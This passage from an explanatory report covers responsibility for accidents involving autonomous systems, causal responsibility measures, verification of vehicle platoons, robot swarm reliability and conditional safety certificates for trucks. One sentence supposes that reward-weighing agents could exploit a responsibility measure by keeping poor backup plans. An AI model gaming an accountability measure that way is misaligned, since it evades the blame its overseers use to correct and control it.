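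One reply is that the important decision was the earlier one to sell the lift. The manufacturer could not predict that the lift would strand this executive, but it knew that a lift learning by trial and error would sometimes strand somebody. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without adequate warnings. He distinguishes this from responsibility for what the lift did, and adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to sell.

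So the disagreement is largely about how specific foresight has to be. Matthias also imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a child. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, this case leaves little gap in responsibility, because anyone who sells a robot that can change how it walks can foresee collisions. A gap remains where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm, or where people foresaw it and were right to accept the risk, as with the cancer program.

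*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. *What's my role?* cites an argument by Munch and colleagues that a gap can even be welcome, because it spares people unfair blame and because machines can relieve them of hard decisions. *What's my role?* itself rejects leaving gaps alone, arguing that unclear responsibility exposes people to unfair blame and makes it harder to learn from accidents.

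Someone can still be liable or in breach of a duty when there is a gap in blame, although Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together. He notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can share the cost through taxes and insurance. Two decades later, The Irish Times (2023) reported his more political view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

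### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, blame may not stay unassigned for long. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator in Elish's account absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

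Automation tends to create such positions. The machine does the routine work, and a person has to watch it and step in during the rare, difficult moments when it fails. If an accident follows, that person is the last human who could have prevented it. *What's my role?* uses a related term, "liability sink", and gives the example of a self-driving test car, run by a division of Uber, that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim out of court.

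The driver was distracted, and intervening was her job, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But the company had deactivated the car's automated braking, analysed the risks poorly and done little to monitor her attention, and no court tested its liability for any of this. Her case is a reason to doubt that responsibility gaps spare people unfair blame, because the operator is the easiest person to blame when nobody has settled what the designers and managers must answer for.

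### Whether a swarm can be responsible

Responsibility might instead belong to the group as a whole. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the idea of group agency. List holds that a firm or a state can be an agent in its own right if it represents its surroundings, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue them. A crowd flowing through a public space may have emergent properties, but that does not make it an agent.

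By these conditions, emergent behaviour is a poor sign of group agency. Robots that jam a junction while giving way by local rules are like a crowd, because each robot has a destination but the group has no goal that the jam serves. The same robots come closer to group agency when the route planner directs them, because the planner has a map of the corridors and a list of deliveries to complete, and acts through the robots.

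A group can perform well collectively without having any goals of its own. List describes a study in which Nicholas Miller combined students' multiple-choice exams by taking the most common answer to each question. The resulting imaginary student did much better than the average real student, although it was only a way of counting answers.

Even a fleet that met List's conditions would be hard to hold accountable. List notes that corporate liability fills some responsibility gaps, because a company can pay compensation when none of its employees, managers or directors is individually liable. A court can take a company's assets, but List leaves open what the equivalent would be for an AI system. The hospital's robots own nothing, while the hospital and its suppliers have assets and are organizations, the familiar kind of group agent.

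Some philosophers object to holding even these groups morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes critics who deny that a group can be a moral agent distinct from its members, and others who think collective responsibility is unfair to individuals. In practice, holding the hospital responsible could also let the manager who cancelled the trial avoid blame. Group responsibility is more convincing as a fallback, after an inquiry has looked for responsible individuals.

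### Putting a number on each contribution

An inquiry that finds several contributors may want to compare them. Suppose three staff members watch the hospital's corridor cameras from separate rooms, and the system sends a porter to clear a blockage only if at least two of them press an alarm. One evening, none of them presses an alarm and the blockage remains.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) applies a strict test based on a principle from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. The paper interprets this as having had an action that would have guaranteed prevention whatever anyone else did. None of the three staff had such an action, because a single alarm would have achieved nothing. Under this test, nobody is responsible, even though no machine learned anything and the rules were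 clear. If one alarm had been enough, all three would be responsible.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that act decisive. An act that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one voter's choice could decide the result, so each vote has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has degree 1.

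For the silent staff, k is 1, because if one colleague had pressed the alarm, either of the others could have brought the total to two. Each person's silence therefore has degree 1/2.

These degrees add up to 1½ rather than 1, so they cannot be shares. The Shapley value, from game theory, does produce shares. The three people can change from silence to pressing the alarm, one after another, in six possible orders. In every order, the second person to press makes the difference. Each person is second in two of the six orders, so each receives a share of 2/6, or 1/3.

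| Silent staff | Alarms needed | Degree of responsibility (each) | Shapley share (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In this example, the degree depends on how many alarms were needed, while the Shapley share depends on how many people were silent. The degree measures how close one person came to being able to change the outcome alone, and the share divides a fixed total among everyone who could have helped. If the hospital wanted to split a £90,000 bill equally among people in equal positions, Shapley shares would come to £30,000 each, whereas charging each person half would collect £135,000. The Shapley share would not show how much depended on one person, because it would be 1/3 whether the system needed one alarm or three.

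Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. They also suggest an engineering use for it. A component with degree 1 for some outcome is critical to that outcome, so a fault-tolerant design should have no component with a high degree.

They define a person's blame as the expected degree of responsibility across the situations that the person thought possible beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

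By the same calculation, three staff members can leave a corridor blocked and each bear little blame. Suppose each thought there was a 90 per cent chance that both colleagues would press the alarm, and a 10 per cent chance that neither would. Each person's blame for staying silent is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what someone should have known than about what they actually believed. If training had warned the staff that colleagues stay silent 60 per cent of the time, each person's blame would rise to 0.3.

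Some evidence suggests that the measure resembles ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group playing a triangle-counting game. The Chockler–Halpern model predicted their judgements better than either a simple counterfactual model or one based on how far each player's count was from the correct one. This supports the measure as a description of how people judge, but those judgements may not be fair. The measure also ignores intentions, and Chockler and Halpern say that it is not enough to answer moral questions.

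### Agents that see only part of the situation

A robot's actions often depend on what it has seen another robot do, which makes it harder to work out what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extend causal responsibility to agents that act over several steps and may see only part of the situation. In their model, each agent has an "information state" containing whatever it uses to choose an action. The model also represents chance events, so an analyst can replay an episode with one action changed and the same chance events.

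In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and always poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. An influential definition by Halpern and Pearl counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had gone into the wine and the assassin had still poisoned it. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

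Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition avoids this result. It starts with a minimal set of actions that would have changed the outcome if they had all been different. An action in this set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the altered episode. If the agent would have had different information, the action is only a contingency, meaning a condition under which the cause makes a difference. The bodyguard's choice is neither, because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

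An agent's degree of responsibility is then a weighted average over every pairing of a cause with one of its contingencies. For each pair the agent gets m/k, where m is the number of its own actions in the cause, and k is the number of actions in the cause plus the number of other agents' actions in the contingency. Another poisoning shows why k leaves out the agent's own actions in the contingency. An assassin has two chances to poison a glass and does so at the first. If he would have done nothing at the second, the Chockler–Halpern method gives him degree 1. If he would have used the second as a backup, two actions have to change to save the victim, so his degree falls to 1/2 even though he was more determined to kill. The new method gives him 1 in both cases.

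*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that weigh a reward, such as a shorter journey, against the responsibility they might bear for a collision. Such an agent could exploit a measure that assigns less responsibility to agents with bad backup plans.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on 250 simulated card games in which a team of two failed to win. One five-round draw had 19 combinations of causes, alternative actions and contingencies. In six-round games the team took 12 actions, and in at least half of those games, two or more actions were causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition but would be contingencies under the new criterion. When the researchers corrected for departures from their criteria, the maximum total change in the two players' degrees of responsibility was between 50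 and 112 per cent, depending on the method. The results show that the choice of definition matters a great deal, but not which definition is right, because a card game has no independently correct answer.

All of this is harder to apply to a real accident. The experiment assumed that the analyst knew every agent's decision rule and every relevant chance event, and it searched through all the alternatives. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaced the exhaustive search with a more selective one. But different causal models can fit the same observed behaviour and imply different outcomes had the agents acted otherwise, and faster computation does not determine which model to use.

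The records may also lack necessary detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a software agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses another company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request, but not who started the task or how the add-on was chosen. The paper proposes measuring the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain. If that fraction is low, neither a human investigator nor an automated failure attribution program has enough information.

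### Mapping duties before an accident

Some of the missing information is about people's duties, which an organisation can write down in advance. *What's my role?* provides a diagram notation for recording them, with the same kinds of actor as Porter and colleagues' scheme. Rectangles stand for "occurrences", which are decisions, actions or omissions, and an asterisk marks any that belong to an AI system. Document symbols stand for resources, such as a data set or a warning. Labelled arrows show the sense in which an actor is responsible for an occurrence, who uses each resource, and who is subordinate to whom.

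The analysts then go through the diagram with guidewords, much as the engineer did with the centrifuge. They ask whether each task might be missing, insufficient, duplicated, late, incorrect or assigned to the wrong actor, and whether any actor has too much to do.

In one case study, a program predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. A clinician sees the prediction during a consultation and can overrule it. The diagram also includes the developer, the regulators, the companies that made the software tools, and the staff of many clinics who entered the training data over the years.

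Working through it exposed several problems. Nobody was assigned to check the software tools, although a bug in one could distort predictions unnoticed. Nobody was responsible for establishing good practice in developing such a system, because accepted guidance for AI in medical devices did not yet exist. Gaps in the training data could make predictions worse for some groups of patients, so the analysts made the developer responsible for assessing the data and compensating for any gaps where possible.

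The most useful finding was that the proposed remedies repeatedly relied on the clinician to discuss the prediction with the patient, consult the program's explanation or use clinical expertise. Each remedy is sensible alone, but together they could lengthen the consultation and overload the clinician. A program meant to help clinicians may instead leave them bearing risks that other people created. Someone who reads each remedy separately could easily miss this, and the hospital could make the same mistake by listing "staff will intervene" beside every fault in its robots.

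The map does not show how much blame each actor would deserve. If poor training leads to a wrong treatment, *What's my role?* suggests that the developer may be morally responsible for the poor training, while the clinician would probably be held accountable for the decision. The paper gives no firm criteria for weighing the two and leaves the size of each causal contribution to future work. Some assigned tasks may also be impossible to carry out fully. The developer may have no access to the tools' source code, and nobody can test the program on every combination of patient data.

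It is also unclear how many important problems the method misses. The analysts were also developing the diabetes program, so they knew it unusually well. Support for their findings comes mainly from expert and peer review. They suggest comparing the map with a real incident if one occurs, but causing one for that purpose would be unethical.

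## Formal proofs and simulations of vehicle platoons and robot swarms

Someone assigned by a map of duties to test carts against cabinets still needs a way to do it. Engineers can begin with formal proof or simulation before any robots arrive. Researchers have tried these methods on robot swarms and on vehicle platoons, which are lines of road vehicles that follow one another automatically. Some also ran the same software on real machines and discovered what their models had left out.

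### Checking a platoon's decisions and timing

A model checker starts from a system's initial state, works out every state that could come next, and continues until it finds no new ones. If a state breaks a rule, the checker can print the steps that led to it. Suppose a program for a car joining a platoon tracks whether the leader has agreed, whether the car has changed lane, and whether automatic steering is on. These three yes-or-no facts have eight possible combinations. If the program always takes the steps in that order, the checker reaches only four of them, and the car never changes lane without agreement. If the programmer forgot to make the car wait for the leader, the checker finds the error one step from the initial state.

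Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, applied this method to software for joining and leaving a platoon. A professional driver drives the lead vehicle, and the vehicles behind it control their own speed and steering. To join in the middle, a car sends a request to the lead vehicle, which instructs the vehicle behind the requested place to drop back and sends its approval once the gap is open. The joining car's driver changes lane manually, and automatic speed control then brings the car up to the vehicle ahead. When the car is close enough, automatic steering switches on, and the lead vehicle instructs the vehicle behind to close up again.

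The program that makes these decisions stores "beliefs" (such as that the leader has agreed) and goals (such as joining the platoon), and uses them to choose its next action. Kamali and colleagues wanted to check the program that would run in the vehicle, not a simplified copy. The only checker that could do this for such programs was too slow for a whole platoon and could not handle time, so they divided the problem.

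To check decisions, "Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning" runs the verification tool AJPF on one vehicle's program and represents the rest of the platoon only by the messages and sensor readings that the program might receive. To check timing, it replaces each program with a diagram of its inputs and outputs, adds clocks, and uses Uppaal to examine a leader and three followers together.

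Kamali and colleagues then had to show that the two results could be combined. The decision check allows the leader's reply to come after any delay, so it covers whatever delays a real platoon would have. The timing check can use simplified decision programs because the real ones take almost no time to decide. No requirement combines a car's beliefs or decisions with timing, as "the car believes within five seconds that it has changed lane" would. Under these conditions, a platoon that passes both checks meets both sets of requirements.

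The decision check established that a car never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed, and never turns on automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead. It also established a liveness property: a car that asks to join and eventually gets agreement will start to change lane. The timing check showed that the neighbouring vehicle has always made room before a car gets permission, and that a completed join takes between 50 and 90 seconds. The timing check took less than three seconds in Uppaal. The decision check took about 20 minutes in the published set-up, although the paper also mentions 12 hours for some properties.

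### Assumptions about sensors, radio and other vehicles

The decision properties concern the car's beliefs, which may be false. Suppose automatic steering may come on only within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead, and a faulty sensor reports 15 metres when the true gap is 40. The program turns on the steering and still satisfies the property. The proof also assumes that the speed and steering controllers work, which Kamali and colleagues left to control engineers. *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies* (2018) presents formal models of such controllers, some relying on a vehicle's own sensors and others on messages between vehicles.

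The timing model contains only the leader and its followers, and the followers all run the same program. It leaves out lorries with another maker's software and motorists who pull into the open gap. The leader handles one request at a time, because a car that leaves while another is joining beside it could cause a crash. This rule also shortens the check, since the vehicles' actions can overlap in fewer ways. Kamali and colleagues note that adding vehicles to the model would extend it to longer platoons, but each length would need its own check.

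The assumption that no radio message is ever lost is harder to accept. It rests on the grounds that a platoon with unreliable radio would dissolve, but dissolving a platoon at speed is itself a manoeuvre, and the proof does not cover it. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in a preprint of the same study, explained that they had left out the procedures for late messages because adding them made the problem too large for the checker to verify any property. The proof therefore relies on an unverified procedure for when the radio fails.

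Kamali and colleagues also describe an error that the checker missed. The program had no plan for a failed lane change, but the checker could not find this because every lane change succeeded in their first model of the car's surroundings. They discovered the error when they ran the program in a driving simulator, and then corrected both the model and the program.

This mistake was in the same part of the safety argument as the network supplier's half-second guarantee in the hospital. The argument for combining the two checks requires a model of the surroundings that allows everything the real surroundings could do, and the first model allowed less. Even in the final version, the researchers supplied only inputs they considered realistic, because checking every combination would have taken too long. They acknowledge that this does not show how the program would respond to completely unexpected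 input.

### One stuck robot among ten

Unlike a platoon, which depends on its leader, a swarm seems able to lose any of its members. Winfield and Nembrini observed in *Safety in Numbers* that researchers often call swarms robust but less often support the claim with theory or experiment. Bjerknes and Winfield tested this claim in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* by disabling robots in a swarm of ten.

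The robots were e-pucks, small wheeled machines common in laboratories, and their task was to move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light was reaching it, but not where the light came from. It turned away from any robot that came too near. After 2.5 seconds without having to do so, it turned towards its neighbours, which it located by their flashing infrared signals. Robots in the beacon's light kept slightly farther from their neighbours than shaded robots did, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon. This emergent behaviour needed at least five robots.

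A robot that lost all power became an obstacle, and the others went round it. A robot whose sensors failed might wander off. The worst case was a robot whose motors failed while its electronics still worked, because it stayed in place and kept sending the signal that attracted its neighbours. Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the rest of the swarm took to break free, with ten runs for each case.

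| Failure | Mean time to break free |
|---|---|
| None (time needed to leave one point behind) | 328 seconds |
| One robot without power | 387 seconds |
| Two robots without power | 453 seconds |
| One robot with failed motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with failed motors only | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

One dead robot added 59 seconds, a small delay compared with the variation between runs. One robot with failed motors added 551 seconds. When two robots had failed motors, the swarm broke down completely in four runs, and in the others up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones. A robot with failed motors would therefore probably do less harm if it also switched off its signal, provided it could detect the fault. The hospital's equivalent would be a cart that cannot move but still reports that it is available, so the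 planner keeps giving it deliveries.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield began with a standard reliability model in which a system of N parts works if at least k of them do. If robots fail independently and run for an average of m minutes before failing, the chance that one is still working after t minutes is r = e^(−t/m). The chance that at least k are working is the sum of C(N, i) rⁱ (1 − r)^(N−i) over i from k to N, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N.

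The calculation uses k = 5, because the task needs five robots, and m = 480 minutes, from an earlier study that followed 13 robots from three manufacturers for two years. For ten robots, the formula gives a reliability of 0.995 after 100 minutes, 0.92 after 200 and 0.71 after 300.

This calculation assumes that a failed robot does not affect the rest. To represent motor failures, Bjerknes and Winfield required at least 90 per cent of the robots to keep working until the swarm had broken free. The swarm's width grows with the square root of the number of robots, N, so a bigger swarm has further to go. Its speed also falls with the square root of N, so the time to break free is proportional to N. The ten-robot trials took 879 seconds with one failed motor unit, or about 88 seconds per robot.

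A bigger swarm also has more robots that can fail. On average, a robot fails every 48 minutes in a swarm of ten and every 12 minutes in a swarm of 40. The table applies the model to four swarm sizes.

| Robots | Minutes to break free | Failures expected in that time | Failures allowed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
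| 100 | 147 | 26 | 10 | Less than 0.001 |

Only the first row describes a swarm of the size that Bjerknes and Winfield tested. The other rows assume that larger swarms would slow down and spread out as predicted and could still tolerate 10 per cent failures. The 480-minute figure came from other robots, and the researchers suspected that their own were less reliable because of a weak battery connector. The model also treats every failure as the worst kind, which makes it too pessimistic, and treats failures as independent, which could make it too optimistic if all the robots share a software fault. The exact sizes in the table are therefore uncertain, but the reason for the decline is convincing. Each added robot increases both the failure rate and the recovery time.

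Redundancy protects this swarm against robots that shut down completely, as long as enough remain. It gives much less protection against a robot that has stopped doing its job but still influences the others. Millard (2016) likewise notes in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* that adding robots does not solve the problems that partly failed ones cause. Bjerknes and Winfield limit their general conclusion to tasks that need teamwork. If each robot could reach the beacon alone, adding robots would increase the number that arrive, unless they got in one another's way. Even so, this one counterexample refutes the claim that swarms are robust by nature.

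The model suggests that a swarm of 70 robots could reach a reliability of about 0.9, the same as a swarm of 20 of the original robots, if the robots ran for an average of 24 hours before failing instead of eight. Robots could also detect and isolate faulty neighbours, though a partial failure may be hard to recognise from outside. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tests predictive maintenance that deals with gradual faults before they hinder the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, this maintenance performed as well as or better than waiting for faults to appear.

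### From a blocked path to a measurable limit

Engineers have to define what counts as failure for a whole swarm, but international standards for service and industrial robots cover individual machines. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a six-stage assurance procedure for swarms, adapted from guidance on machine learning. Its example is a swarm that stores and fetches jackets in a cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 people.

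The procedure begins with scoping, in which engineers describe the venue, the robots and the hazards, such as a blocked path through the cloakroom. They also set safety requirements for the swarm before deciding how it will work. In the next stage, they turn these requirements into measurable limits. For the cloakroom, fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery site at any time, where "stationary" means not having moved for more than 10 seconds. Every robot outside the delivery site must also move at least once every 100 seconds.

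Other limits apply when parts of the swarm fail. For example, if half the wheels stop working on half the robots, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10 per cent. This is demanding because two immobile robots out of ten could make the swarm of e-pucks fail, though a cloakroom robot would still have some working wheels. Robots must also travel at less than 0.25 metres a second within 3 metres of a guest, and at less than 0.5 metres a second within 2 metres of trained staff.

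These limits can be tested, but the first two do not fully cover the hazard. In a swarm of 50, four robots may stand still at once without breaking the 10 per cent limit, and four could be enough to block a doorway. They would break the 100-second limit if they stayed still, but not if they shuffled back and forth. Neither limit depends on where the robots are, which matters most when people need to get out.

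In the third stage, engineers specify the data and tests. They decide which sensor readings each robot may use, how far it can communicate, and which floors, crowds and faults the tests must include. They also settle details such as when a box counts as delivered. In the cloakroom, all four of its feet must be inside the delivery zone. In the fourth stage, engineers design rules for individual robots, by hand or with an automatic search, and test whether the swarm then does its job.

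In the fifth stage, engineers verify the swarm's behaviour against each safety limit, using a method suited to that limit. Abeywickrama and colleagues recommend simulation or physical tests for broken wheels, because these are hard to describe mathematically. For the limits on stationary robots, they suggest a probabilistic model of how long robots spend in each state. In the last stage, engineers install the swarm, record how they expect real use to differ from the tests, and try the swarm in realistic conditions with a way to shut everything down. Each stage contributes part of the argument in the safety case.

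Abeywickrama and colleagues carried out only some of this for the cloakroom. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers report that they validated all but one in a simulated copy of a 4-metre by 4-metre laboratory. The exception was a requirement that people carry devices that report their location to the robots, and the speed limits near guests could depend on this information. The researchers do not give collision counts, stopping times or other numerical results, and they leave a complete worked example to future work.

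The simulated room was also too small to test whether robots slow down as they approach a guest. A guest in the middle would be within 3 metres of every corner, so every robot would have to move slowly all the time. AERoS is a useful way to organise the work, but the published example does not establish that a cloakroom swarm would be safe.

### What physical trials add

Few researchers test swarms in their intended operating conditions. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 recent conference papers on controlling swarms, verifying them or assigning them tasks. Only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment, and 1 per cent used more than three aircraft outdoors.

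Phillips and colleagues flew eight small drones in a field. Every half-second, each drone calculated a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for errors in its position and speed, and broadcast the box to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered. To test this, the researchers ordered all eight drones to fly to the same point.

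The drones' software was developed in a simulator, where it ran in the same packaged form as on the drones, but the simulated radio delivered every message without realistic delay. In the field, each drone received on average about 60 per cent of the messages it should have. The longest delay was just under a second in the first set of flights and almost 2.8 seconds in the second. Each box covered four seconds, so the longer delay used up most of that time.

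Each drone sends a message every half second, so two drones flying towards each other at their top speed of 10 metres a second get 10 metres closer with each message lost. If 40 per cent of messages were lost independently, the chance of losing eight in a row, or four seconds' worth, would be 0.4⁸, about 0.07 per cent. Such a run would be more likely if losses came in bursts. The prediction also starts from the drone's current motion, so a sharp turn can make the last box received misleading until a new one arrives.

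Phillips and colleagues report that the drones avoided all collisions in 140 flights, counting each drone separately. The trials included six flights of all eight drones together. Even if all 140 counted as independent trials, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 2 per cent per flight.

The flights also exposed a programming error. The software had 0.005 seconds to calculate each box but sometimes took about 0.016, because it started another round of refinement whenever any time was left. Phillips and colleagues changed it to start a round only if it predicted that the round would finish in time, which cut the longest time to 0.0053 seconds. By their calculation, each drone's computer could then check boxes from nearly 4,000 other drones, but they expect the radio to become overloaded long before that.

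Behaviours developed in simulation can work on real robots even when the conditions differ. In *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies* (2025), a robot's software was trained to identify the leader of a swarm entirely in simulation, with 15 robots and 20 decisions a second. It still identified the leader among seven real robots while making only five decisions a second. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) reports that real robots reproduced the intended group behaviours, with a discrepancy that it attributes to imperfections missing from the simulator. These trials did not test how often the behaviours fail.

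A proof covers every situation in its model, while a simulation covers only a sample. Even so, the driving simulator showed that the platoon had no plan for failed lane changes, because it allowed a failure that the formal model did not. The drones' simulator could not reveal the radio losses because it did not simulate them.

Engineers can add such discoveries to their models. *Pogosim* (2025), a simulator for small swarm robots, includes message collisions and losses and runs the same control code as the real machines. But in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, Rueß (2022) objects to the term "digital twin" because it implies a match with reality that no model can provide. The drones illustrate his point. All eight had the same hardware, software and settings, yet in one set of flights two had a much wider range of radio delays than the others, and Phillips and colleagues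 did not establish why.

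## Engineering trials of run-time certificates and whole-system hazard analysis

Radio delays varied so much in Phillips and colleagues' drone flights that an engineer who approves such a system in advance cannot be sure the delays will stay within an assumed limit in operation. One response is to certify each machine separately, subject to conditions that the machines check when they meet and while they work together. Another is to analyse the whole system, including its people, for commands that could be dangerous even when every part works. Engineers have applied these ideas to trucks, factory robots and quarry vehicles, mostly in research projects rather than in daily service.

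### Certificates with conditions

In a hypothetical platoon, two trucks drive at 22 metres a second (about 80 km/h), and the leader sends a radio message whenever it brakes. If the message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and both trucks brake equally hard, the follower travels 22 × 0.1 = 2.2 metres before it begins to slow, so the trucks end up 2.2 metres closer together. If the link fails, the follower's driver has to notice the leader's brake lights and react. If that takes 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 33 metres.

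With a gap of 10 metres, a working link leaves 7.8 metres in reserve for other differences, such as worn brakes. Without the link, the follower hits the leader at that gap, and needs a gap of 40.8 metres to keep the same reserve. An unconditional certificate for a 10-metre gap would be wrong whenever the link was down, and one for a 41-metre gap would lose much of the fuel saving from driving in another truck's slipstream.

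A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, allows both gaps and sets out when each is safe. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts*, a description by the German research institute behind the method, engineers still assess each machine largely in the classical way, but they issue modular certificates that the machines can compare when they meet. For the follower, the procedure might be:

1. The maker lists the guarantees that the truck might be able to give, from best to worst. Here they are safe following at 10 metres, safe following at 41 metres, and no automatic following.
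2. For each guarantee, the maker lists its demands on the other truck. Following at 10 metres demands that the leader report its braking at once.
3. The maker adds run-time evidence, which consists of yes-or-no checks that the truck makes as it drives. It might check that messages arrive within 0.1 seconds, that its brakes have passed a self-test and that its driver is watching the road.
4. The maker joins these conditions with "and" and "or". The 10-metre guarantee holds if the leader reports its braking and messages arrive in time and the brakes are healthy. The 41-metre guarantee holds if the brakes are healthy and the driver is watching. The last guarantee has no conditions, so it is always available.
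5. Safety assessors examine the argument for every guarantee before the truck goes on sale.
6. On the road, the leader works out which of its own guarantees hold and sends the result. The follower adopts the best guarantee whose conditions hold, and it keeps checking.

People construct the safety argument in advance, so the trucks only have to fill in the yes-or-no answers and combine them, which takes very little computing power. This is assume-guarantee reasoning in which the machines check some of the assumptions themselves. Kamali and colleagues' platoon proof assumed that no message was lost, whereas here a lost message changes which guarantee applies.

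When the link fails, the guarantee for the 10-metre gap lapses and the follower has to drop back. If it drives 3 metres a second slower than the leader, opening the extra 30.8 metres takes about 10 seconds, and a hard stop by the leader during that time could cause a collision. The certificate therefore has to cover the change from the shorter gap to the longer one. The follower could, for example, brake as soon as a message is overdue, without waiting for its driver.

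### Two trucks in a worked design

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, worked out such certificates for an industrial case, a platoon of two trucks. A person drives the leader, and the platooning system controls the follower's speed. The hazard is a gap shorter than the safe distance, for which they used a formula that Intel and Mobileye published in 2017:

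safe gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2c

Here v is the follower's speed, u is the leader's speed and ρ is the follower's reaction time. The follower might accelerate at up to a during that time and then brake at as little as b, while the leader might brake at up to c. The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance, and the last gives the leader's. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

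Suppose both trucks travel at 22 metres a second and the follower reacts in 0.3 seconds. Let a be 1, b be 5 and c be 9.81 metres per second squared, where the value of c is a limit that Reich and colleagues give as an example. The follower needs 56.4 metres to stop and the leader needs 24.7, so the safe gap is 31.7 metres. The distance travelled at constant speed during the reaction time accounts for only 6.6 metres of this. Most of the rest comes from assuming that the follower brakes much less hard than the leader. If the follower could prove that it could brake at 7 metres per second squared, the gap would fall to 17.5 metres.

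An engineer can therefore handle an uncertain quantity by assuming its worst value, which requires a longer gap between the trucks, or by measuring it on the road, which requires a trustworthy monitor. Reich and colleagues identified five ways in which the gap could be too short, such as underestimating the follower's braking distance or overestimating the leader's. They assumed worst-case values for braking and acceleration, and they monitored both trucks' speeds. For the reaction time, they assumed a worst-case computing time and had the follower check the radio delay as it drove. The monitors have to be very dependable, because a gap that is too short has the highest of the four risk ratings in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard.

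The gap depends on both trucks, so the designers also had to decide which one would be responsible for keeping it safe. They chose the follower because only it can bring the platoon to a safe state when the link is down, and they did not want to rely on the leader's driver to do so. The leader's main task is to report its own speed, because its sensors measure this better than the follower can from behind.

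The leader can determine its speed by measuring how fast its wheels turn or by calculating it from the engine's speed. If both methods work, its certificate guarantees that the reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high. If the wheel measurement fails, the limit is 4 km/h. The follower's certificate uses these guarantees.

| What happens | Leader's reported speed is too high by at most | What the follower can guarantee |
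|---|---|---|
| All checks pass | 2 km/h | Safe platooning with a small gap |
| The leader's wheel measurement fails | 4 km/h | Safe platooning with a larger gap |
| Messages take 300 milliseconds or more | 2 km/h | No safe platooning |
| The follower cannot determine its own speed | 2 km/h | No safe platooning |

Overestimating the leader's speed matters because a leader that is slower than it reports will stop in a shorter distance. With the invented numbers above, an error of 2 km/h would add 1.2 metres to the safe gap, and an error of 4 km/h would add 2.4 metres. Losing the wheel sensor would therefore widen the safe gap by about 1.2 metres, whereas with a one-level certificate it would have ended the platoon.

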